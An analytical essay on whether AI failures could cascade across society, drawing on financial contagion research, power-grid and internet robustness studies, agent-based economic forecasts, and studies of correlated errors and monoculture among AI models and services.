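Sherratt and colleagues explain that a forecast hub fixes the type of event, the place, the period and the format for probabilities, so that every team answers the same question. A hub for AI harms could start with counts like these:

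| Harm | Weekly count | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| AI failures | Organisations that lose an AI service for more than an hour; errors in a random sample of AI outputs | Voluntary reports, which may rise because people become more alert |
| False information | Accounts that see or share claims that fact-checkers have judged false under fixed rules | Changes in what the platform shows people or in what fact-checkers choose to examine |
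| Opinion | A fixed panel's answers to the same questions, including how much they vary | People leaving the panel, or answering differently because they have seen the questions before |

The counting method has to stay the same. Gerlee and colleagues couldn't score predictions of Swedish infections because the country kept changing whom it tested. Incident reports about AI could have the same problem, which is why the table includes a random sample of outputs. The hub would also need the total number of users or organisations at risk, since twice as many failures could come from twice as much use.

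Each failure record should include the time, the supplier and the model version. If 100 organisations lose service in the same minute and share a supplier, a common cause is likely. If failures follow the links between organisations over several days, contagion is more plausible. Forecasters should also predict the largest number of organisations to fail within an hour, because a weekly total could hide it.

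For false information and opinion, the hub would also need comparison groups, ideally with randomly assigned access to an AI tool, to show how much of a change AI had caused.

The CDC had supported open forecasting challenges for influenza since the 2013–14 season, and *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* credits them with helping the COVID-19 hub start quickly in 2020. Forecasters of AI harms could practice in a similar way on minor outages, which happen often enough to show within a year or two whether anyone can beat the baseline.

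## Does the record in banking, power grids and whole economies support them?

Most of the mechanisms in arguments that AI failures could cascade across a society come from banking and power grids. Economists and engineers have checked several of these mechanisms against bank balance sheets, models of electricity flow and the crisis of 2007–2009. But financial crises and large blackouts are rare, so forecasters have far fewer chances to check predictions about them than about epidemics, where they get a new count every week.

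### How one default can cause another

In default contagion, a bank fails to repay its debts and the losses wipe out a lender's capital (its assets minus its debts). Suppose bank A has capital of 4 and has lent 10 to bank B. B fails and repays half, so A loses 5 and fails too. Bank C also has capital of 4 and has lent 6 to A. If A also repays half, C loses 3 and survives. If C had lent 10, it would have lost 5 and failed, even though a diagram of who lends to whom would look the same.

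In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) simulated such defaults among 1,000 banks, using a version of Watts's threshold model. Each bank lent 20% of its assets to other banks, split equally among its borrowers, and had capital equal to 4% of its assets. Failed banks repaid nothing. If one borrower defaulted, a bank with four borrowers would therefore lose 5% of its assets and fail, while a bank with six would lose 3.3% and survive. For each average number of borrowers they tested, Gai and Kapadia generated 1,000 random networks, made one bank fail in each, and counted the networks in which more than 5% of the banks failed.

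When banks had three or four borrowers on average, about 80% of the initial failures spread that widely. With more than eight, at most five in 1,000 did, but when they did, every bank failed. Gai and Kapadia call this kind of system "robust-yet-fragile". Extra links divide each loss among more lenders, so one default rarely brings down another bank. But if several banks fail, the survivors are likely to have lent to more than one of them.

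Gai and Kapadia suggest that real financial systems are in this range, because contagious crises are rare in developed countries and banks have many links. That is weak evidence, since crises would also be rare if contagion hardly ever happened.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that dense connections make a system more stable under small shocks and more fragile under large ones. Suppose each of ten banks has capital of 4, owes the same amount to every other bank, and must pay its depositors first. One bank loses 13 on its mortgages. Its capital absorbs 4, and the other nine banks lose 1 each and survive. If the banks instead formed a ring, with each owing money to only one other, the second bank would lose 9 and fail, the third would lose 5 and fail, and the fourth would lose 1 and survive.

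The fully connected system survives until the first loss exceeds 40, the combined capital of all ten banks. Above that, they all fail if they owe each other enough to pass on such large losses. Glasserman and Young (2016), in a survey also called *Contagion in Financial Networks*, point out that international rules now make it hard for losses this large to spread, because a bank may lend no more than 25% of its capital to any one other bank. In the example, this would limit each bank's loss from the first failure to 1. The rule doesn't limit how many other banks a bank can lend to or borrow from.

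### Why dominoes add little on their own

Bank A lost 5 and had capital of 4, so if its remaining assets had kept their value, its creditors would have lost only 1 in total. C lost 3 only because the example assumed that A's failure destroyed value, for instance through legal costs or hurried sales. When a failure destroys no extra value, each bank's capital absorbs part of the loss, so less of it reaches the next bank.

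Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, used this idea to limit how much the links between banks can add to expected losses. They compared a banking system with an otherwise identical one in which the banks had no debts to each other. In a slightly simplified form, their result is

extra expected loss ≤ δ / (1 − β)

as a fraction of the expected loss without links. Here δ is the highest chance that any bank's own losses on outside assets, such as mortgages, wipe out its capital. β is the largest share of any bank's debts that it owes to other banks.

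A bank passes on losses only if they exceed its capital, so the expected overflow is at most a fraction δ of the expected shock. At most a fraction β of the overflow falls on other banks, at most β² on their lenders, and so on. The total loss is therefore at most 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times the overflow.

Glasserman and Young estimated β at 0.43 using data from European stress tests. If δ is 1%, links between banks add at most 1.75% to expected losses. If each failure also destroys an amount equal to half the bank's shortfall, the limit rises to 4.2%. The calculation doesn't require knowing who lends to whom, and it holds even if many banks suffer losses at once.

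The proof requires that very large losses not be too common, so it covers bell-shaped and exponential distributions of losses but not power laws. The limit also depends heavily on δ, and would be 35% at a crisis-like δ of 20%. Average losses can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe. If five in every 1,000 bank failures led to total collapse, the collapses might add little to expected losses while bank failures were rare, but regulators would still want to prevent them.

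### What spread the crisis of 2007–2009

The rescue of the insurer AIG in September 2008 is the closest the crisis came to a chain of defaults. AIG had sold banks guarantees on assets that included risky mortgages. The US government provided the money to pay those banks, and the official inquiry concluded that AIG's collapse could otherwise have brought them down. But as Glasserman and Young explain in their survey, most of the guaranteed assets hadn't lost enough for AIG to owe anything under the guarantees. AIG ran out of money because the banks demanded collateral when the guarantees became more likely to pay out.

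Lehman Brothers did default, but the aftermath looked more like a run. A money-market fund that held Lehman's debt had to close, and investors then pulled money out of similar funds, including some that had lent Lehman nothing. Companies that relied on those funds for short-term borrowing lost a major source of cash. The withdrawals slowed after the Treasury guaranteed the funds' assets.

Shared holdings had already led to losses at hedge funds in August 2007, when some funds that traded by algorithm sold shares to raise cash. Their sales caused losses at funds with similar strategies, which then sold too. The similar strategies were a common cause, and the selling then passed losses from fund to fund, even though the funds had not lent to each other.

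The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that actual defaults caused about a third of the losses banks suffered because the other parties to their contracts became less creditworthy. The other two-thirds came from falls in the market value of contracts with parties that had become more likely to default.

Forced sales can also be costly. *Fire-sale spillovers and systemic risk* (Duarte and Eisenbach, 2015) considers a 1% fall in the price of assets that US securities dealers had financed with short-term secured loans. It estimates that the resulting sales would cost the dealers 8% of their capital on average over the years studied, and over 12% during the crisis.

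Caccioli and colleagues report a similar pattern in simulations based on real interbank loans. The failure of a few banks rarely sets off a chain of defaults, but loans between banks can greatly amplify losses when banks also hold the same assets and sell them under pressure.

This evidence understates the damage defaults could do, because governments stepped in to prevent them. Nobody knows how many banks would have failed if AIG had defaulted. Still, a model of only loans and defaults would have missed most of the ways the crisis spread.

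### Whether network measures gave a warning

Gai and Kapadia warned in a draft dated March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, that past resilience was a poor guide to future contagion. The warning was sound, but it did not predict the crisis. Most claims that networks showed early warning signs come from research done afterwards.

Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, examined 44 quarterly maps of lending between Dutch banks, the last from 2008. The numbers of banks and links showed no sign of the approaching crisis. The researchers then counted small patterns, such as pairs of banks that lend to each other, and compared the counts with those in random networks.

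When the random networks matched only the real network's size and number of links, the patterns changed abruptly in 2008. Squartini and colleagues write that these measures let them "see" the crisis but not "foresee" it. When the random networks also matched each bank's number of lenders and borrowers, the patterns began to drift in 2005, three years before the crisis.

That drift could be a real warning, but the researchers knew when the crisis had happened, and they studied only one banking system and one crisis. They also examined three kinds of pair and thirteen kinds of triple under several benchmarks, which gave them many chances to find a signal. Boettiger and Hastings's remedy would be to check how often the same drift appears in banking systems that don't collapse. A regulator would also need to know the actual loans, because the signal disappears when the network is reconstructed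 from each bank's totals, as regulators often have to do.

Duarte and Eisenbach's index of vulnerability to forced sales started rising quickly in 2004 and had tripled by 2008. It uses the size of banks' holdings, their debts and how fast they would have to sell, so it is more clearly connected to losses than a count of links is. But they calculated it afterwards, and an earlier summary of their work discusses what would have followed "had our estimates been available at the time".

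Minoiu, Kang and colleagues (2013) found in *Does Financial Connectedness Predict Crises?* that banking crises were more likely when a country's own financial connections increased and its neighbours' decreased. The published version (2015), which covers 1978 to 2010, reports that connectedness could give early warning, especially of the crises of 2007 to 2010. Those crises prompted the research, so the next wave would be a better test. Some other researchers have reported that measures of connectedness improve out-of-sample predictions of European banking crises, but those crises were also already known.

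In their 2016 survey, Glasserman and Young concluded that nobody had yet established a compelling link between standard network measures and financial stability. They cite a German study in which banks more central in the network were less likely to default. In an Austrian study, centrally positioned banks did more damage when they failed, but the failures were simulated, so the result may reflect the simulation's assumptions.

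### Hubs, routers and power lines

Claims about attacks on hubs rely even more on the shape of the network. In 2000, Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási compared what happens when nodes fail at random with what happens when an attacker removes the best-connected ones. On a map of the internet, removing a random 2.5% of nodes left the average shortest path between the others unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. They concluded that scale-free networks tolerate accidents well but are extremely vulnerable to attack. (How many real networks are scale-free is itself in dispute.)

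John Doyle and colleagues replied in 2005 that this misdescribes the internet's hardware. A router, the device that forwards data between links, has a limited capacity. One that can handle 1,000 units of traffic could serve ten links of 100 units or 1,000 links of one unit. Engineers therefore build the core of the internet from routers with a few fast links and put the hubs, which have many slow links, at the edges, where they connect customers. Destroying a hub cuts off its own customers but leaves most other traffic intact.

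Doyle and colleagues showed that networks whose nodes have exactly the same numbers of connections can differ enormously in how much traffic they carry and in what happens when a hub fails. Doyle's team studied routers. Albert's team mapped connections between whole networks, such as those of internet providers, and a map of that kind can't support a claim about destroying equipment.

Doyle and colleagues thought the internet's more serious weaknesses lay in the rules its machines rely on, which an attacker or a faulty machine could misuse. The CrowdStrike outage was this kind of failure, because computers accepted the faulty update through a channel meant to protect them.

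In power grids, the physics matters even more, because electricity divides among all available paths rather than following the shortest one. More of it flows where the resistance is lower. Suppose three lines carry 120 megawatts from a power station to a city, and each switches off above 70. The third line has twice the resistance of each of the others, so the lines carry 48, 48 and 24 megawatts.

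If a tree brings down the first line, the second has to carry 80 megawatts and the third 40. The second is overloaded and switches off, which leaves the third with all 120, so it switches off too. The city goes dark, even though the two remaining lines could have carried 140 megawatts between them. A model based only on whether the city is still connected would not have predicted the blackout, because two lines still reached the city after the tree fell.

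In 2010, Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack tested how much this matters. They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network. They used two measures of damage based only on the network's shape, and a third based on a simulation of power flow and the resulting blackout.

Targeted attacks did more damage than random failures on all three measures, which supports the general warning about them. But the most damaging kind of attack depended on the measure, and across individual simulations the shape-based scores correlated only mildly with the size of the blackout. A grid operator who relied on those scores could easily have protected the wrong equipment.

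### Forecasting whole economies

Statistical offices publish economic growth figures every quarter, so economists can test their models far more often than people who study banking crises can. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria with one agent for each of its about 8.8 million people and more than half a million firms, in 62 industries. They took most of the model's settings from census data, business statistics, national accounts and input–output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. This left them less freedom to adjust the model until it fitted.

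For each forecast, the researchers set the model to match the economy in a given quarter and ran it forward up to twelve quarters. In each simulated quarter, the agents form expectations about growth and inflation, firms hire and borrow, and customers pick sellers partly at random, favouring large firms and low prices. The forecast is the average of 500 runs. They did this for 39 starting quarters, from early 2010 to late 2019, and compared the errors with those of standard statistical models and of the kind of model central banks commonly use.

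The paper concluded that the agent-based model could compete with rival models in forecasting growth, inflation, household consumption and investment. This is an achievement because critics had said that agent-based models could be made to fit any past data but couldn't predict anything. The model also forecasts individual industries, which many standard models can't do.

But the rivals are fairly easy to match. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) notes that central banks' standard models have been no more accurate than simple benchmarks for forecasts more than one quarter ahead. It puts the error of the OECD's forecasts at about 1.5 percentage points, which is large for rich economies that often grow by only one or two per cent a year.

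The model also contains a simple forecast of its own. Its agents predict output with the rule

next quarter's output = a × this quarter's output + b

where output is in logarithms and the agents re-estimate a and b as data arrive. When a is close to 1, as it usually is, they expect growth to continue at a steady rate, and their decisions help make that happen. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from this rule and not from the millions of interactions. Removing the interactions while keeping the rule would be one way to find out.

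The test period also began after the 2008 crash and ended before the pandemic, so it provides little evidence of how the forecasts perform in a crisis. Because the 39 forecasts overlap, they cover only about three separate three-year periods, which makes the longest forecasts hard to judge.

Central banks in Canada and Italy have since developed versions of the approach. The paper *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents the Italian project's software, describes the original model's short-term forecasts as competitive with standard ones. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) added housing and a more detailed credit market, and made out-of-sample forecasts for all 38 OECD countries, a broader test than one small, stable economy can provide.

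In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna apply a similar model to the 2008 recession, the euro-area debt crisis and the pandemic. They argue that standard models miss crises because economists usually solve these models by assuming that the economy stays close to its normal path, which suppresses the feedback that makes crises grow. This is a plausible reason to prefer simulation, but all three crises had already happened, and knowing about them may have influenced what the modellers included. A forecast published before the next recession would be more convincing.

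### What the links between AI systems have to carry

A map of which organisations use which AI model shows only the links, like a diagram of who lends to whom. To predict a cascade, a researcher also needs to know what passes along each link and how much of it the receiver can absorb. For a hospital, this includes how many decisions depend on the tool, how often staff check its answers, and how long they could work without it. A supplier that sends appointment reminders for 500 clinics may be the largest hub on the map and still matter less than one that calculates drug doses for 20 hospitals.

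Glasserman and Young's work shows that researchers don't always need to map the whole network. For AI outages, a regulator could start by asking each organisation how much work would stop if its AI service failed and how much of that work its staff could take over, since spare staff would absorb disruption as capital absorbs a bank's losses.

Their reassuring result doesn't carry over to AI errors. A bank's loss shrinks as it spreads because creditors divide it and their capital absorbs part of it, but a faulty update or a wrong answer can be copied to every customer without shrinking. Whether it causes harm then depends on how many customers catch the error.

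Fear can spread between institutions even when a network map shows no link between them. It did so among the money-market funds, and among the NHS trusts that shut down their systems during the WannaCry attack although they were not infected. If one hospital's AI tool made a fatal mistake, hospitals with unrelated tools might switch theirs off. A model that included only shared suppliers would miss those shutdowns.

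## Do AI systems fail together?

A shared AI model can do harm without breaking down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms can make worse choices by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what either firm used before.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 4 and Cal is worth nothing. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person left on its list. Each firm's own staff rank the candidates correctly 80% of the time and otherwise put Ana behind Ben and Cal. A vendor's algorithm makes that mistake only 6% of the time, but it gives both firms the same list.

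If both firms rely on their own staff, Ana goes unhired only if both overlook her, a 4% chance (20% of 20%). If both use the algorithm, the chance is 6%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 6.80 | 6.52 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.36 | 6.70 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with 6.70 instead of 6.80.

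Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap, provided the errors in the rankings meet certain conditions. One condition is that the firm that picks second does better when the firm that picks first has a less accurate ranking. Under some other patterns of error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps.

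The loss can also be small. It was about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, the average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In my example, an algorithm that overlooked Ana less than 4% of the time would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

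### Rejected everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with, such as job applicants whom every firm turns down. Average error rates may not reveal this. If three companies each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates, the error rate is 20% whether they reject the same two people or six different ones, but only rejecting the same two leaves anyone without an offer.

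Bommasani and colleagues measure it as a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If systems fail independently, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 1. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared observed and expected failures for commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, testing three services on each of eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the three services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their failures were independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%, a ratio of about 4.9. Joint failures exceeded the independent rate on all eleven datasets.

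Improvements to individual services did little to reduce the failures they shared. Cases that both other services also got wrong made up 27% of the errors an improving service could have fixed, but only about 10% of the errors it did fix.

One possible reason AI systems fail together is that they share components. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, training systems on the same data reliably made their outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Training only a thin layer on top of the model made outcomes more alike than retraining all of it.

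People's decisions can be homogeneous too. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. Hiring may be different. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected if the firms' decisions were independent. Where employers used the hiring algorithms examined in the paper, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

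That doesn't mean more people end up jobless. If fifteen people compete for ten jobs, five will miss out however the firms choose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes this point, but adds that when all the firms use one algorithm, fewer people may start with any chance of a job.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Firms that buy AI models from different suppliers may still get similar answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the average was 42%, compared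 with 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who switches to a leading model from another company may therefore avoid fewer of the old model's mistakes than they would expect.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that used language models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. Random choice is a poor standard of comparison, though, because some applicants are unsuited to the job. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if the firms all used the same model, because the favoured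 applicants had more offers to choose from.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. CAPA is 0 when models agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. If these two models actually agree on 80% of questions, their CAPA is about 0.42. The full version uses the probability a model assigns to every option, so it also reflects the model's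 confidence.

In a study of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA, even though the study compared each model only with models from other developers. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A hospital that has one AI tool check another's work could therefore miss errors if the two tools are similar.

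Even when models are similar, a person failed by one may get a correct result from another. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested for both monoculture and the opposite worry, multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different results for no good reason. It compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four wordings of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all failed the same person. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the prompt was reworded.

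### The difficulty objection

In all these comparisons, models may fail together because some cases are hard rather than because the models share flaws. Suppose two models share no data or code, and neither model's errors affect the other's. Each gets 5% of easy cases and 80% of hard cases wrong. If 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard, each model has an overall error rate of 20%. A researcher who knew only that rate would expect both to fail on 40 cases, but they would both fail on about 130, two of them easy and 128 hard.

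Researchers can adjust for this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A simple version is

probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. The researcher fits these values to the data and subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If two models' leftovers still rise and fall together, difficulty doesn't explain all of their agreement.

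*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this adjustment to the same two leaderboards. Garg had worked on the study of correlated errors and Raghavan on the original theory, so they were testing a claim their own research had helped to spread. The paper treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option could count as difficult. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

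But the adjustment can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model were a copy of one original, they would all get a given question right or all get it wrong. The adjustment would then attribute their agreement entirely to the questions being very easy or very hard. Jo and colleagues saw this happen with OpenAI's models, which looked almost unrelated when analysed alone. Their correlation appeared only when the analysis included other companies' models.

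Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough formula can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work. The Hugging Face models were more varied and formed two clusters, which matched who had built the models better than accuracy or subject did. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture.

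Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reports an even larger drop on 27,842 questions, from a median CAPA of 0.498 between models to a median correlation of −0.018 after adjusting for difficulty. These are different measures, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the association is due to difficulty. Only about 4% of possible model pairs had enough questions in common to compare, and others can't repeat the full analysis from the published files. In a new test of ten AI services on 1,500 questions, a small positive association of 0.068 remained. The adjusted results agree with those of Jo and colleagues but have the same weakness, since the adjustment can count a shared blind spot as question difficulty.

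Numerical estimates avoid part of this problem. On a hard question, independent models should make large errors, but some should guess too high and others too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models tended to miss in the same direction. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 after removing a general tendency related to the size of the quantity. At a correlation of 0.65, the effective-number formula counts the 15 models as about 1.5 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text, but the correlations alone can't rule out that people make the same errors.

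In a narrower reply to the objection, Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Comparisons with people give mixed results. Toups and colleagues found that all three commercial services misread some photographs of faces whose expressions people agreed on. But on the skin images that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the AI models failed together no more often than independent models would.

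Which figure to use depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know how often every hospital's tool will miss the same tumour needs the unadjusted rate of joint failure, because a missed tumour harms the patient whatever the cause. Choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause, since hospitals need better scans if the tumour is hard for anyone to see, but if only the models miss it, a human reader would help and a second AI tool might not.

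### Three failures outside the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI services will stop working at the same time comes from actual failures, because benchmarks measure only whether models get the same questions wrong.

The CrowdStrike outage had a common cause, a faulty update, so a model of contagion would have predicted no spread. Counting the computers that ran the software and were online to receive the update would have given a close estimate of how many crashed. CrowdStrike said the faulty file was available for 78 minutes, and Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. About a third of the US hospitals in the scans had disruptions. A forecast based on the share of computers would have badly underestimated the effect on hospitals, because a hospital has many computers and can be disrupted when only a few important ones fail.

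On November 18, 2025, the internet company Cloudflare sent an oversized configuration file to the machines that relay its customers' traffic, and many of the machines crashed. ChatGPT and Claude, made by rival companies, both became unavailable to many users. A forecaster could have predicted this shared failure from a list of the two companies' suppliers, but not by comparing the models' answers. The previous month, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud had taken down the AI search engine Perplexity along with Snapchat and Signal. In both cases, a forecaster would have needed to know which services relied on the supplier and which had a working alternative.

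Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, are a test of the opposite kind. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, The Next Web reported that month. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget reported in December that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

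Counting the websites that used PHP would have given an upper limit on the damage and a very poor forecast of it. A faulty update does its harm automatically, whereas a security flaw harms a site only if an attacker gets there before the repair. If attackers reach an unrepaired site at a rate α per day and owners repair sites at a rate μ per day, the share attacked first is

α / (α + μ)

If repairs take two days on average and attackers would take 200 days to reach a typical site, about 1% of sites are attacked before they are repaired. If attackers also take two days, half of the sites are. The network is identical in both cases, and before the event nobody knew how fast attackers would move. Five days without reports of mass attacks is also a short time, since some break-ins go unnoticed for much longer.

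Insurers have to price this uncertainty. A November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen warns that using several AI providers may not prevent simultaneous failures. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), apparently independent systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) adds that failures could therefore spread across whole industries. The Cloudflare outage supports the claim about shared infrastructure, but the difficulty objection applies to the claim about shared data and ways of making decisions.

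*AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) reports that the study also explains why such risks are getting harder to price. As with the 100 hospitals, sharing leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the worst case far more likely. An insurer might cover 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the firms fail independently, the insurer would lose more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If a single shared fault causes all the failures, it would lose $1 billion in one year out of 100. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re raises the same concern in a white paper, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. The white paper warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many sectors and countries at once, and that these losses are hard to model with existing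 methods.

### Incident data that would settle the question

For outages, the missing information is mostly about suppliers' suppliers. An incident record would have to list the cloud company, the network company and the underlying model as well as the firm that sold the tool. It would also have to include whether the organisation had a backup and whether it worked. With a few years of such records, forecasters could test whether shared suppliers are a better predictor of which organisations fail together than a simple baseline, such as each organisation's past outage rate.

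To check whether AI tools get the same cases wrong, hospitals could take a random sample of past cases in which a later test, such as a biopsy, settled the diagnosis. They could give these cases to each AI tool they use and to doctors who don't see the tools' answers. Researchers could then count the cases that every tool got wrong but few of the doctors did. This count would be better evidence of a shared blind spot than any adjustment based on the models alone.

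A supplier could run a more direct test by giving a new version to a randomly chosen half of its customers first. Because the two halves would face equally difficult cases, a jump in identical mistakes among the customers with the new version would have to come from the update. Releasing updates in stages would also limit the damage from a bad one, since the remaining customers could refuse it.

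## Do shared AI models make markets crash?

Financial regulators worry that AI will make investors act alike. In June 2026, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden, said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, according to Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

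Markets have had this problem without AI. In October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in portfolio insurance, a formula-based strategy of selling shares as prices fell, so each fall led to more selling. The hedge-fund sell-off of August 2007 was another case. Kohli argues that AI advisers could bring the same pattern to ordinary investors. Kohli's model of how correlated AI decisions could cause a market-wide loss is the most detailed so far.

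### Kohli's simulated market

The model is agent-based and covers 20 large US companies. It starts from actual daily share returns between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks, and adds the effect of trades by AI-advised clients. The simulated advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models.

1. The program assigns each client to an AI provider. In the baseline, one provider has 80.5% of the clients, which was its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.
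2. Each client's agent forms a view of how every share will perform. Of the variation in these views, 40% is particular to the client and 60% comes from the AI model. Just under half of the model's part (48%) is common to all providers, and the rest differs between providers. Agents also expect recent trends to continue, as language models tend to.
3. The agent adjusts the client's target portfolio to fit its view, but only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a flat day, and it rises by 15 percentage points for each standard deviation that the market moved.
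4. Automated risk rules check the portfolio every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which cuts holdings when price swings exceed a limit. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves holdings once the client has lost more than 15% from the peak.
5. The agents' orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next day's risk checks.

For example, suppose a client normally keeps 60% of the portfolio in shares and has a volatility limit of 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility reaches 24%, the rule halves the client's holdings.

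The price impact follows a square-root law, which traders have found to describe large orders well:

price fall = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed selling / normal daily volume)

If daily volatility is 2%, unabsorbed selling equal to a quarter of a day's volume pushes the price down by 1%, and a full day's volume pushes it down by 2%. Four times the selling only doubles the fall, which limits how far a cascade can go.

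Kohli also considers a simpler case, in which prices fall in proportion to the selling. If each 1% fall causes enough selling to push prices down by a further κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ). The same formula gives the average size of an outbreak when κ is replaced by the reproduction number.

The percentages in the second step explain Kohli's estimate that the clients' views vary like those of about two independent investors. Two clients' views correlate at 0.60 if they share a provider and at 0.29 (48% of 0.60) if they don't. Two clients chosen at random share a provider about 66% of the time, so the average correlation is about 0.49. With very many clients, the effective number of independent investors is 1/0.49, or about 2.0.

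### What deepened the simulated falls

Kohli measures danger by the five-day fall in the market that the agents cause in the worst 1% of periods. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Doubling the agents' share made the fall nearly 40% larger. The fall was about one and a half to two times as large as with traditional automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client monthly. Yet the market's volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A supervisor who watched only volatility would therefore miss this risk.

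Provider concentration did not make these falls worse. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had no measurable effect, whereas changes to the automated trading made a large difference:

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap the agents' trading on heavy days | −35% |
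| Give clients' risk rules different settings | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

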